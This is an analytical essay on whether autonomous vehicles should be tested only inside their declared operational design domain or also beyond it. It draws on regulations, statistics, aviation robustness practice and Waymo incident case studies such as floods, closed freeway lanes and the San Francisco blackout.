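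In the flood case, much depends on what counts as a safe location, which negotiators have not settled. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises their papers up to November 2026. Canada proposed listing possible resting positions, such as in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. A working group postponed the question of what to do when the place where a vehicle stopped may have contributed to a collision. A shuttle that brakes to a halt in the middle of the water has stopped in its lane. The passenger wants to know whether it has reached an acceptable state, and a test that records only "vehicle stationary" would not show that.

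On testing, the rules set a method and leave most of the numbers to the maker. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. Instead, the maker must produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by a company that sells testing software, quotes several of the relevant paragraphs of Regulation No. 185:

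- The maker must explain how the chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and must state the metrics and targets used to judge this.
- The scenarios must include some in which the system has to start a fallback.
- Assessors must check that simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case.
- The evidence must also cover "foreseeable operating conditions and events in the intended area of operation".

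The first two items are almost exactly what supporters of this view ask for, which is to test the domain, its edge and the exit. The last item fits their view less well. An area of operation is a place, and a flood from a blocked drain is foreseeable there even though the ODD excludes it. Foretellix takes the paragraph to include conditions "at and beyond ODD boundaries", but that wording does not come from the passage it quotes. The paragraph could also be read more narrowly, as requiring evidence only that the shuttle recognises the flood and falls back. On either reading, it would be hard to argue from this paragraph that a maker may leave the flood out of the tests altogether.

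The official guidance may eventually settle the matter. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum should adopt it in March 2027, and that a second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029, will return to how makers describe ODDs. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the negotiators replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" in the draft entry on features that operate outside their ODD. The new wording is more neutral about blame, which seems fair because a flood can put a shuttle outside its ODD without any fault in the shuttle.

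The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended, takes much the same approach to the edge of the domain as the UN rules. As first adopted, it required a system to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD, anticipate exits, and carry out a manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition on reaching a boundary. It was more concrete than the UN rules in that it named conditions the system must be able to recognise, such as rain, fog and light levels, and gave an indicative safety target of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one fatality per ten million hours. Assessors also had to judge whether the maker's safety concept dealt with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. The EU rules therefore also base the tests on the ODD without entirely limiting them to it.

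### The statistical argument

Regulators ask for "reasonable coverage", which is vague. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter, 2023) proposes a stricter standard. It objects that the conformity assessments in the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, would create trust in systems that nobody had properly tested. It argues that a trustworthy assessment needs three elements: a definition of the application domain precise enough to draw samples from, a minimum performance level that depends on the risk, and a test on independent random samples from the domain.

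Testers need a stated domain to estimate a failure rate. The rate is defined over a population, and they cannot draw a random sample from a population no one has specified. A tester who picks the most interesting scenarios by hand may find more faults, but cannot convert the number of faults into a rate.

Suppose testers can draw shuttle trips at random from those that stay within the ODD. Let p_D be the probability that the shuttle fails on such a trip, and suppose that n independent trips produce no failures. The largest p_D that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves

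(1 − p_D)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p_D ≈ 3/n when n is large. After 3,000 trips without a failure, the testers can therefore state that the shuttle fails on at most about 0.1% of trips within its ODD. If the minimum performance is one failure in a thousand trips, it passes.

But the passengers also take the other trips. Let q be the share of all trips that meet a condition the ODD excludes, and p_E the probability of failure on those trips. The failure rate over all trips is

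p = (1 − q) p_D + q p_E.

The probability of the test result was (1 − p_D)³⁰⁰⁰, and p_E does not appear in it. The result would have been just as likely if the shuttle handled every flood perfectly as if it drowned its passengers in every flood, so it cannot favour either possibility. Say that one trip in 200 meets an excluded condition, so q = 0.005, and take p_D at its upper bound of 0.1%. Over 100,000 trips, this gives:

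| Failure rate in excluded conditions (p_E) | Failures on trips within the ODD | Failures on other trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 100 | 0 | about 100 |
| 10% | about 100 | 50 | about 150 |
| 100% | about 100 | 500 | about 600 |

All three rows fit the same test data, and more testing of the same kind wouldn't help much. Even if the testers could prove that the shuttle never fails within its ODD, the total could still be anywhere from 0 to 500.

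Supporters of this view can reply that they only made a claim about the ODD. More constructively, they can point out that their test plan includes the exit. Suppose the testers draw 300 random exits and the shuttle reaches a safe state in all of them. By the same formula, the fallback fails in at most about 1% of exits, so the 500 excluded trips now account for at most about 5 failures. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.) With a tenth as many tests, the testers have removed nearly all of the uncertainty in the table.

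I find this a persuasive case for testing exits.

Testers must still decide which exits to sample. If all 300 involve rain that slowly grows too heavy, they show little about how the system handles suddenly meeting water around a bend. Somebody has to describe the conditions just outside the ODD and how often each occurs, because the ODD does not contain that information.

Independence is also harder to achieve than it looks. If the testers ran the 3,000 trips over 30 days, at 100 trips a day, all the trips on one day shared the same weather. In the worst case, where a day's trips all succeed or all fail together, the testers have 30 independent results and can only bound the failure rate at about 9.5%.

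Severe failures pose a different difficulty because the minimum performance must be much stricter. To show by sampling alone that a fleet meets the EU's indicative target, testers would need about 30 million hours without a fatality, which would take a thousand shuttles running ten hours a day more than eight years. The statistical method therefore works best for failures that are fairly common or that testers can reproduce easily, such as missed pedestrians in recorded images. For deaths, testers have to apply it to simulations or to substitutes such as near misses.

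### The domain as a probability distribution

A list of permitted conditions isn't enough for random sampling, because it doesn't include how often each condition occurs. The September 2026 paper *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes modelling the ODD as a probability distribution, which would include these frequencies.

The overall failure rate can depend heavily on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the shuttle fails on 0.01% of dry trips and 1% of trips in permitted rain. If it rains on a tenth of trips, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%. In a wet November when it rains on four trips in ten, the rate is about 0.41%. The shuttle is still within its ODD, but it fails almost four times as often. A maker who publishes a single failure rate should therefore also publish the distribution of conditions used to calculate it.

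A distribution doesn't remove the gap in the table, though. Random sampling will never produce a flood if the distribution gives floods a probability of zero. Even at a realistic probability of, say, one in 100,000 trips, 3,000 random trips have only about a 3% chance of including a flood. Testers can deliberately draw more floods and correct for this afterwards, but they first have to decide that floods belong in the model.

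Replacing the list with the distribution would also be a mistake, because a condition's frequency doesn't determine whether it belongs to the ODD. Someone would have to choose a probability below which conditions are excluded, and that cutoff could exclude an ambulance with its siren on just because it is unusual.

### Correcting the domain instead

The main objection to this approach is that the maker sets the limits of the declared domain, but conditions on the street can fall outside them. The British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA proposes defining the target operational domain alongside the ODD, because the conditions a system is designed for may differ from those it meets in deployment. This could answer the objection while keeping a stated scope.

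For the shuttle, this would mean asking the city's drainage engineers about the bend before writing a test plan. They might report that the drain blocks about once a year. The maker would then know about the mismatch between the two domains and could redesign the shuttle, change the route, or suspend the service when a storm is forecast. This weakens the incentive to write a narrow ODD, since floods would still be documented even if the ODD excluded them. It also gives testers a principled list of exits to sample from.

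Someone who still wants to test only within the declared domain might argue that any hazard found in the target domain should be added to the ODD. If this were done for every foreseeable hazard, testing within the ODD would cover them all.

This works for some hazards. Suppose the maker rewrites the ODD to permit streets where standing water may lie ahead, and to require the shuttle to stop at least five metres short of any water deeper than five centimetres. The flood is now an obstacle within the ODD, much as Koopman and Fratrik classify it. A tester can check the maker's claim, which is only that the shuttle can see the water and stop, not that it can drive through.

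This works because the shuttle is still in good condition when it has to respond. The water is ahead of it, its sensors work and its brakes grip. Thick smoke drifting over the street from a burning building, however, could blind every sensor at once. If the maker adds such smoke to the ODD, it claims to have designed the shuttle specifically to function in it. Stopping blind, along the last path the shuttle detected, is not enough to support that claim. If stopping always counted as functioning, every vehicle with working brakes would have an unlimited ODD, and a city could no longer use the ODD to learn where the shuttle can provide a service. The maker should exclude the smoke from the ODD and still test what happens when it arrives.

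An ODD that included every foreseeable hazard, with a depth, a distance and a response for each, could also become too large to manage. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* warns that very detailed ODD descriptions can become intractable, and suggests starting with a coarse definition and adding detail only where it affects the vehicle. Each new entry combines with all the old ones, so a maker who adds the flood has to consider it at night, in rain, and with a cyclist between the shuttle and the water.

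A maker can include a hazard in the ODD without overclaiming when the shuttle can detect it in advance and has a defined response it can still carry out. Other foreseeable hazards have to stay outside the ODD but within the target operational domain. Testers who accept HORIBA MIRA's proposal have a written list of those hazards, so they can't leave them out of the test on the grounds that the conditions outside an ODD are endless. The flood at the bend, for example, has a location, a likely depth and a rough frequency. The remaining disagreement is over how far past the water's edge the test should go.

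## The case for testing hazards beyond the declared domain

Suppose the testers have sampled the exits, and the shuttle has stopped short of the water every time. They could finish there, or they could tow the shuttle into thirty centimetres of water, switch on the driving system, and see whether it cuts the motor, unlocks the doors and calls for help. Four arguments favour further testing, although not all of them justify a test in water this deep.

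None of them implies that the shuttle should complete its route through a flood. One definition in NIST's *robustness*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, requires a system to work reliably across a wide range of conditions and to fail gracefully outside that range. *Verification of Robustness for FPGAs and CEH to Meet Compliance to Objectives* (2015), which concerns programmable chips and other electronics in aircraft, sometimes allows the hardware not to work normally under abnormal conditions, as long as it recovers when normal conditions return. A shuttle that waits in the water with its doors unlocked could pass such a test.

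Flood tests also cannot replace tests inside the ODD. A shuttle might let its passengers out during a flood without error and still fail to detect cyclists on dry mornings, which it will encounter far more often than floods.

### Abnormal inputs in aviation software

Aviation still uses the older definition of robustness, which covers invalid inputs and stressful conditions. Certification authorities judge aircraft software against a guidance document, DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, trace the DO-178 series to 1982 and say the current version was completed in November 2011. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft.

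According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), DO-178C defines robustness as the extent to which software keeps operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Typical robustness tests feed the software invalid values, simulate failures of its input data, or cause an overflow in a function that counts time. For the shuttle, the tests might simulate a rain gauge that reports minus four millimetres an hour, a camera that keeps repeating its last frame, and a clock that restarts at zero after reaching its largest number.

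Aviation engineers distinguish such tests from "normal range" tests. Supporters of wider testing conclude that if the shuttle's maker tests only in permitted rain and light, it has run normal-range tests and measured ordinary performance, and should not call the result robustness.

Robustness tests can also cover conditions inside the ODD. On Freiesleben and Grote's account, "detection stays within two percentage points from 0 to 10 millimetres of rain" is a good robustness claim, although every value in that range satisfies the ODD. The aviation tests aren't confined to conditions outside an ODD either, since a camera can freeze on a dry, bright day when every condition in the ODD holds.

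The shuttle's maker has a better objection, also based on DO-178C. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) recounts that under the previous version, some engineers treated robustness tests as additions to the tests they derived from requirements. The current version rules this out by requiring every robustness test to trace back to a requirement. The maker could reply that it has no requirement about floods, so there is nothing to test.

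But the same passage of DO-178C also covers missing requirements. According to a comparison of the two versions by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, developers cannot fully meet the robustness criteria unless their requirements specify the correct response to abnormal conditions. If a test case exposes a gap, they should change the requirements. The FAA's engineers must check that developers have included these responses. On this approach, a missing flood requirement is a defect the maker should fix, and it does not justify skipping the test.

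The maker has to write a pass criterion for the flood first, which also answers the complaint that a tester would have to invent one. *Verification of Robustness for FPGAs and CEH* likewise makes choosing the acceptable responses part of the analysis done before testing.

Abnormal conditions are easier to list for aviation software than for a shuttle, however. An input such as airspeed can be too low, too high or not a number, and an engineer can list these cases quickly. The chip paper describes robustness testing as conceptually simple "once" engineers have a reasonable set of abnormal conditions, but nobody has such a set for a city street. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* still counts robustness as an open challenge for certifying learned components, where the relevant variation is between the inputs in service and the data used for learning. Aviation practice is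 a good reason to require the shuttle's maker to address some abnormal conditions, but it doesn't establish which ones.

### A smaller domain and a better score

If the target circumstances T always equal the declared domain D, a maker can improve a robustness score by shrinking D. In this invented example, a shuttle makes 100,000 trips. It fails on 90 of the 90,000 trips in dry weather or light rain, on 270 of the 9,000 trips in heavier rain up to 10 mm an hour, and on 200 of the 1,000 trips in anything worse. The score is the share of trips inside D that end without a failure. The shuttle and its trips are the same in every row, and only the declared rain limit changes.

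| Rain limit in the ODD (invented figures) | Trips inside the ODD | Failures inside the ODD | Score when T = D | Failures on all trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm an hour | 99,000 | 360 | 99.64% | 560 |
| 2.5 mm an hour | 90,000 | 90 | 99.90% | 560 |

The maker has cut its reported failure rate by almost three-quarters by editing one line of a document, without reducing the number of accidents passengers have.

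The maker can fairly object that the last column assumes the shuttle keeps driving outside its ODD. A shuttle with the lower limit should stop when rain exceeds 2.5 mm an hour, and if it does, the narrower domain makes people safer. Koopman and Fratrik let a maker exclude difficult conditions from the ODD only if the vehicle can recognise when it has left its ODD and mitigate the excursion.

How much the narrower domain helps depends on how well the vehicle does this. Let r be the share of trips in excluded conditions on which the shuttle notices in time and stops safely, and assume that it catches the dangerous trips as often as the harmless ones. The failures on all 100,000 trips are then

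360 + 200(1 − r) with the 10 mm limit, and

90 + 470(1 − r) with the 2.5 mm limit.

If r is 0, both come to 560. If r is 0.9, they come to 380 and 137, so the stricter limit prevents 243 failures. The score is 99.90% in both cases, so a buyer who sees only the score cannot tell a real safety measure from a change of wording. The testers cannot estimate r without testing the shuttle in conditions its ODD excludes.

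A simpler fix would be to publish the share of trips that fall inside the ODD next to the score. The first maker would report 99% and the second 90%, which would reveal that the domain had shrunk. Makers should probably do this anyway, but the share would show only how often the shuttle meets excluded conditions, not what happens to the people on board when it does.

Someone who already tests exits can accept nearly all of this, because r describes how well exits go. The incentive argument is therefore strong against testing only inside the domain but much weaker against testing the domain and its exit. However, with the stricter limit and r at 0.9, 47 of the 137 failures still occur after the shuttle has missed its exit and driven on. To judge how bad those 47 are, and whether a second line of defence could prevent some of them, we need to know how the shuttle behaves well past the boundary.

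### Surroundings that nobody can finish describing

In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and colleagues at the car-parts manufacturer Bosch argue that no complex system in an open context will ever be "perfectly valid", that is, free of all risk. They define an open context as surroundings with infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, some of which appear only after the product has gone on sale. A street is one example, because it has more features than any description can include.

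They consider a system valid if it carries no *unreasonable* risk, and they think developers can meet this standard. They deny only that developers can prove once and for all, before release, that a system meets it.

Poddey and colleagues explain how a test can mislead. Developers can't work with infinitely many characteristics, so they keep the ones they expect to matter for their vehicle. Metal structures beside the road matter to a radar, while heat radiation seems irrelevant to a vehicle without a thermal sensor, unless the heat disturbs its equipment. Once developers have dropped a relevant characteristic, more detailed design work won't bring it back, because each step starts from the previous step's description. Someone has to return to the step where it was lost. Testers usually derive their tests from the same description, so the tests leave out the characteristic too, and the system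 passes. Poddey and colleagues call this a "misleading argument" and consider its effect much worse than that of missing evidence.

For example, the shuttle's engineers might assume that water on a road looks dark and shiny, and build a detector on that assumption. The testers then pour clean tap water onto dark asphalt, and the detector finds it every time. But the water from the blocked drain is brown and covered in leaves, and to a camera it looks much like the street around it.

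Testing beyond the ODD does not escape this problem. A flood test also depends on somebody's idea of a flood, as the tap water shows, and testing ten imagined hazards leaves infinitely many others untested. Poddey and colleagues also regard the *ODD itself* as an open context, which is at least as good a reason to look for surprises inside it. Their main remedy is "assumption monitors", rather than out-of-domain tests. These monitors check whether the assumptions behind a design still hold. Developers should build them so that they don't share the limitations of the design's own model, and keep them running after release. A monitor for the shuttle could compare how hard the motor is working with how fast the wheels are turning, since deep water drags on the wheels whatever colour the water is.

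A monitor only raises an alarm, however, and the system must then respond. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes. The monitor alone cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, drive only in less hazardous conditions or come to a halt. The paper finds that engineers have done less work on specifying reasonable behaviour for when the desired behaviour is impossible, and that choosing and verifying the right fallback is hard. By the time the drag monitor goes off, the shuttle is already in water. Testers need to check the shuttle's response there, because a dry track has neither the drag nor the wet electrics.

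Poddey and colleagues also advise developers to allow for large but expected deviations from normal. A flood at a drain that blocks every year is one example. Their argument gives little help in deciding whether to test a sinkhole, because a sinkhole is not expected.

Koopman and Fratrik make a similar demand because a driverless vehicle has no one to handle the unexpected. When an ordinary bus meets something its manufacturer never considered, the driver has to deal with it, and safety assessments under conventional standards can count on the driver's help. Without a driver, the manufacturer has to build that help into the automation. Koopman and Fratrik therefore want validation to cover excursions into single conditions, such as deep water, and into any untested combination of conditions.

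They also warn against setting a combination aside as "unlikely" without rigorous justification. If one trip in 100,000 meets a flood, a fleet of a thousand shuttles each making 50 trips a day will meet one every two days on average.

### A domain written in human terms

Ryan and McDermid noted that people write operating domains from their own sense of what varies. They think it is unsafe for makers to assume that learned components will cause trouble only at or beyond the edge of the ODD.

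Ryan and McDermid compare a neural network with a physical part that works within a certain temperature range. Engineers design the part for that range, a thermometer shows when the temperature is outside it, and a human operator understands it roughly as the designers do. None of this applies to a neural network, which processes arrays of numbers. They show a photograph in which YOLOv5, an object detector, has labelled street art on a building as a bus. Nothing in the shuttle's ODD excludes murals, and hardly anyone writing an ODD would think to mention them.

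The gaps in what a component has learned can also be large. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, because of the training data available, detects tumours in medical images only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. Someone summarising that system from memory might easily give the range as 40 to 85, which would hide the gap between 45 and 65.

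The mural is inside the shuttle's ODD, and the 55-year-old patient is inside the declared domain too if the summary gives an age range of 40 to 85. Both examples therefore support harder testing within the declared domain rather than beyond it. Ryan and McDermid are unenthusiastic even about that. They think a tighter domain description, more edge cases and more training data would at best "plug a few more holes", possibly at a cost out of proportion to the benefit, and could create false confidence.

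One proposal is to probe the trained component to find out where it actually works, and then protect the whole system against the gaps. Engineers would retrain the component only if a gap is dangerous and no better protection exists, partly because retraining can move the gaps and force them to redo the safety analysis. Its proponents are unsure how feasible the probing is.

Their argument still lends some support to tests outside the ODD. If people set the ODD's boundary for their own convenience, a test just beyond it may expose a weakness that exists on both sides. A detector that mistakes brown floodwater for road might also misjudge where the road ends under a thin film of mud on a permitted wet street. The flood test would then be useful even to a maker who cares only about the declared domain. This is a side benefit that not every out-of-domain test will provide. The argument's more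 lasting effect is to weaken the idea that tests lose all their value once they cross the specified boundary.

### Law and guidance

Some rules in the EU's AI Act extend beyond a system's intended conditions, though none is framed in terms of an ODD. As Tamponi and colleagues report, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds unexpected situations to that list. Article 9 requires the provider to identify, estimate and evaluate foreseeable risks.

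Article 9 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An operator who sends a shuttle out despite a storm warning would arguably be misusing it. If a storm arrives without warning, nobody has misused the shuttle, and the provider would have to address the flooding under the rules on foreseeable risks or on resilience. The provider has to consider the hazard in either case, but the Act does not specify whether the right response is a test, an analysis, a redesign or a warning in the manual.

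Articles 9 and 15 do not bind the shuttle's maker directly, because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval law. The Commission must still take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. The two articles matter more for systems like the model for diabetic eye disease, which could not grade many images taken in poorly lit clinics. Poor lighting in a clinic is easy to foresee, even if the model's documentation specifies good lighting.

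Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirements apply from August 2026 to most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A provider should therefore check its deadline in the text now in force.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, instead requires the maker to write a safety case that addresses how the product detects and responds to departures from its ODD. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular tests. An assessor can therefore ask why a maker has no evidence about floods, but no clause requires a test in thirty centimetres of water.

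SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, goes furthest. It includes the shuttle's predicament in an example of a driverless road vehicle that meets flash flooding outside its domain too suddenly to avoid it. SACE divides the overall safety claim in two, so developers must show both that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe outside it.

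For the second part, developers first describe the main features of the surroundings beyond the domain and work out which situations there could be hazardous. For instance, a drone blown out to sea by a storm needs to account for having only water to land on. They then show that the system recognises the domain's boundary and crosses it safely in either direction.

The next step is to choose a strategy that minimises risk outside the declared domain. Sometimes the best strategy is to return to the domain, as an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can do by rising. A car that meets weather outside its domain can't change the weather, so it needs another strategy, perhaps a set of basic protective behaviours. Satellites already have these. One that has lost contact with the ground can turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the Earth and listen for commands.

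Finally, the developers must produce evidence that the system carries out the strategy outside its domain. This is the closest any of these documents comes to requiring a test in floodwater, although the evidence may also come from simulation or mathematical proof. A maker that follows SACE has to show what its shuttle does in a flood, even though the shuttle is not supposed to operate in one.

Hawkins and colleagues do not expect the description of conditions outside the operational design domain to be exhaustive, since developers can analyse only what they can imagine. They also expect any autonomous operation outside the domain to be brief. They observe that the occupants and other road users bear the risk of an autonomous car, while the engineers who design it judge whether that risk is acceptable. They want the engineers to document and communicate the basis for that judgement. This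 would at least let passengers see why the maker thought a particular test, such as a flood test, was unnecessary.

SACE is much less helpful for choosing the tests. Its coverage questions are about whether the test cases include enough values of each feature of the domain, enough combinations of features and enough of the expected operating scenarios. It has no equivalent questions for conditions outside the domain, so the maker still has to decide how deep the water should be, how many floods to stage, and whether to stage a sinkhole as well.

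## How often deployed systems meet conditions outside their domain

Testing inside the declared ODD and at its exit would be nearly enough if either q, the share of trips on which a vehicle meets an excluded condition, or p_E, the chance of failure on such a trip, were close to zero.

Much of the public evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Two older sets of findings concern Tesla's driver assistance and an Uber test vehicle. All these cases came to public attention because something went wrong or looked alarming. They can't show how often a vehicle left its ODD and stopped safely, because a safe stop doesn't lead to a recall.

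| Case | Condition | Outside the declared ODD? | Did the system notice? | What it did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Antonio, April 2026 | Flooded lane on a 40 mph road | Unclear | Yes | Slowed and went on | None; the car was empty |
| Waymo, Phoenix, April 2026 (6 entries) | Planned freeway closures | Unclear | No | Drove past ramp closure signs | No collision listed |
| Waymo, Bay Area, May 2026 (7 entries) | Freeway lanes closed with cones | Unclear | Not reliably | Drove between the cones | No collision listed |
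| Waymo, October–November 2026 (11 entries) | Closed freeway lanes | Unclear | Not reliably | Entered the lanes | No collisions or injuries |
| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | Power cut across nearly a third of the city | Dark signals inside; the overload unclear | Yes, at most signals | Crossed most signals; some cars waited for remote staff | Ambulance delayed 40 minutes, transit blocked |
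| Waymo, San Francisco, July 2026 | Crowds and gridlock after fireworks | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | No reported injuries |
| Tesla Autopilot, Florida, 2016 and 2019 | Highways with crossing traffic | Yes | No | Kept going | Two drivers died |
| Uber test vehicle, Tempe, 2018 | Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk at night | Unclear | Detected her but did not classify her correctly | Did not brake in time | The pedestrian died |

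Only the Tesla crashes clearly happened outside the stated conditions. To set the target circumstances equal to the ODD, a tester would have to know where the ODD ends, and in most of these cases an outsider can't tell.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit met the hazard in the shuttle example. It detected flood water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a defect notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The notice doesn't name the city, but IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather and reports no injuries.

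The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. This is normal for a fleet with shared software, so a passenger could not avoid the defect by waiting for another car in the fleet.

On the day of the event, four days before it decided on a recall, Waymo changed where and when its cars could run. Its interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude "additional operating conditions" with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The word "additional" suggests that Waymo had already excluded some conditions, but the notice doesn't list them. So the flood itself may already have been outside the ODD, while the road and the weather that led to the flood were inside it.

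This remedy lowers q because fewer cars will come near a flood. It does not lower p_E, the chance that a car that reaches the water will drive into it. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator's reply in May, says that Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

The case supports some kind of flood test. It also counts against the assumption that a vehicle will stop once it detects the edge of its domain, since this car detected the water and drove on. But a test that ended at the edge of the domain could have revealed the fault without putting a car in deep water. The choice of road would have mattered more than the depth of the water, because Waymo's notice limits the defect to higher-speed roads. On a flooded 25 mph street, the car might have stopped correctly every time.

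### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly encountered closed freeway lanes in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed in June and amended in July, lists 13 entries into construction zones. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs on 11 April and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says that in the Bay Area the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

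The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said the car "started freaking out" near a merge. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo stopped freeway driving, started updating the software on 16 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem recurred, and a second recall in November covered 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the filing that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), so the last three incidents happened three days after the update.

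Sources give different dates for those three entries. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incident with three cars on Route 101 to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts it in the previous week, which better fits the recall's date of 9 November.

In a separate incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the "recurring incursions" into active construction zones made Waymo's driverless freeway service an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets.

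It is debatable whether the closed lanes were outside the ODD. Freeways were inside it, and roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving, but a car should no more be in a coned-off lane than on a pavement. Waymo's June remedy improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one, which suggests that the company regards recognising a closure as part of the driving task. On that reading, these failures happened inside the domain, and a supporter of in-domain testing can fairly say that more of it was the right answer. The permit change has now settled the question in California by putting every freeway in the state out of bounds until the DMV is satisfied.

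Other recalls involve failures in ordinary conditions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which cars that had stopped for a school bus could move off while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since asked whether the software fix failed, and that most of the violations came after Waymo had deployed the fix. This record supports the objection that flood tests take time away from testing in ordinary conditions.

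The freeway entries also cluster in time, with 12 of the 13 entries in the June recall falling on two days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same closure, so these 12 entries are much weaker evidence about how varied dangerous closures are than 12 unrelated events would be. They also suggest that one overlooked condition can affect many passengers at once.

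### A power cut in San Francisco

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 is a clear example of a fleet-wide problem. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had planned for this. Its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car may first send remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and it then waits for a reply.

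This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 pm and that answers slowed down. Some cars waited at the dark intersections for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

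SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were there. It probably counted stops instead of cars. It also reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

A stop that seems safe from inside the car can still block other people who need the street. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car had blocked it. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on the way to a working fire. In seven reported incidents, Waymo cars blocked the city's transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on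 those calls, mostly on hold.

The city found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so ending new trips did not clear the streets quickly. SFMTA believes its count is far too low because staff had more urgent work than filing reports, but it acknowledges that its records don't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo likewise says its own count includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers.

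Judging by Waymo's description, every dark signal appears to have been inside the ODD. A test of one car at a dark signal would have gone well, even if repeated at a hundred signals on a hundred ordinary days. The trouble arose because hundreds of cars needed the same remote staff at the same time. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Koopman as saying, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." An ODD that describes the surroundings of one vehicle has no obvious place for simultaneous demand on remote staff, although "communications" on Koopman and Fratrik's list comes close.

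Waymo called the combination of circumstances during the power cut a novel challenge. SFMTA argues, more convincingly, that widespread outages and earthquakes will happen whatever companies call them, and it wants regulators to require emergency plans and joint exercises. It also cites an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a district as blacked out. These are sensible measures, and a rehearsal might have prompted them earlier.

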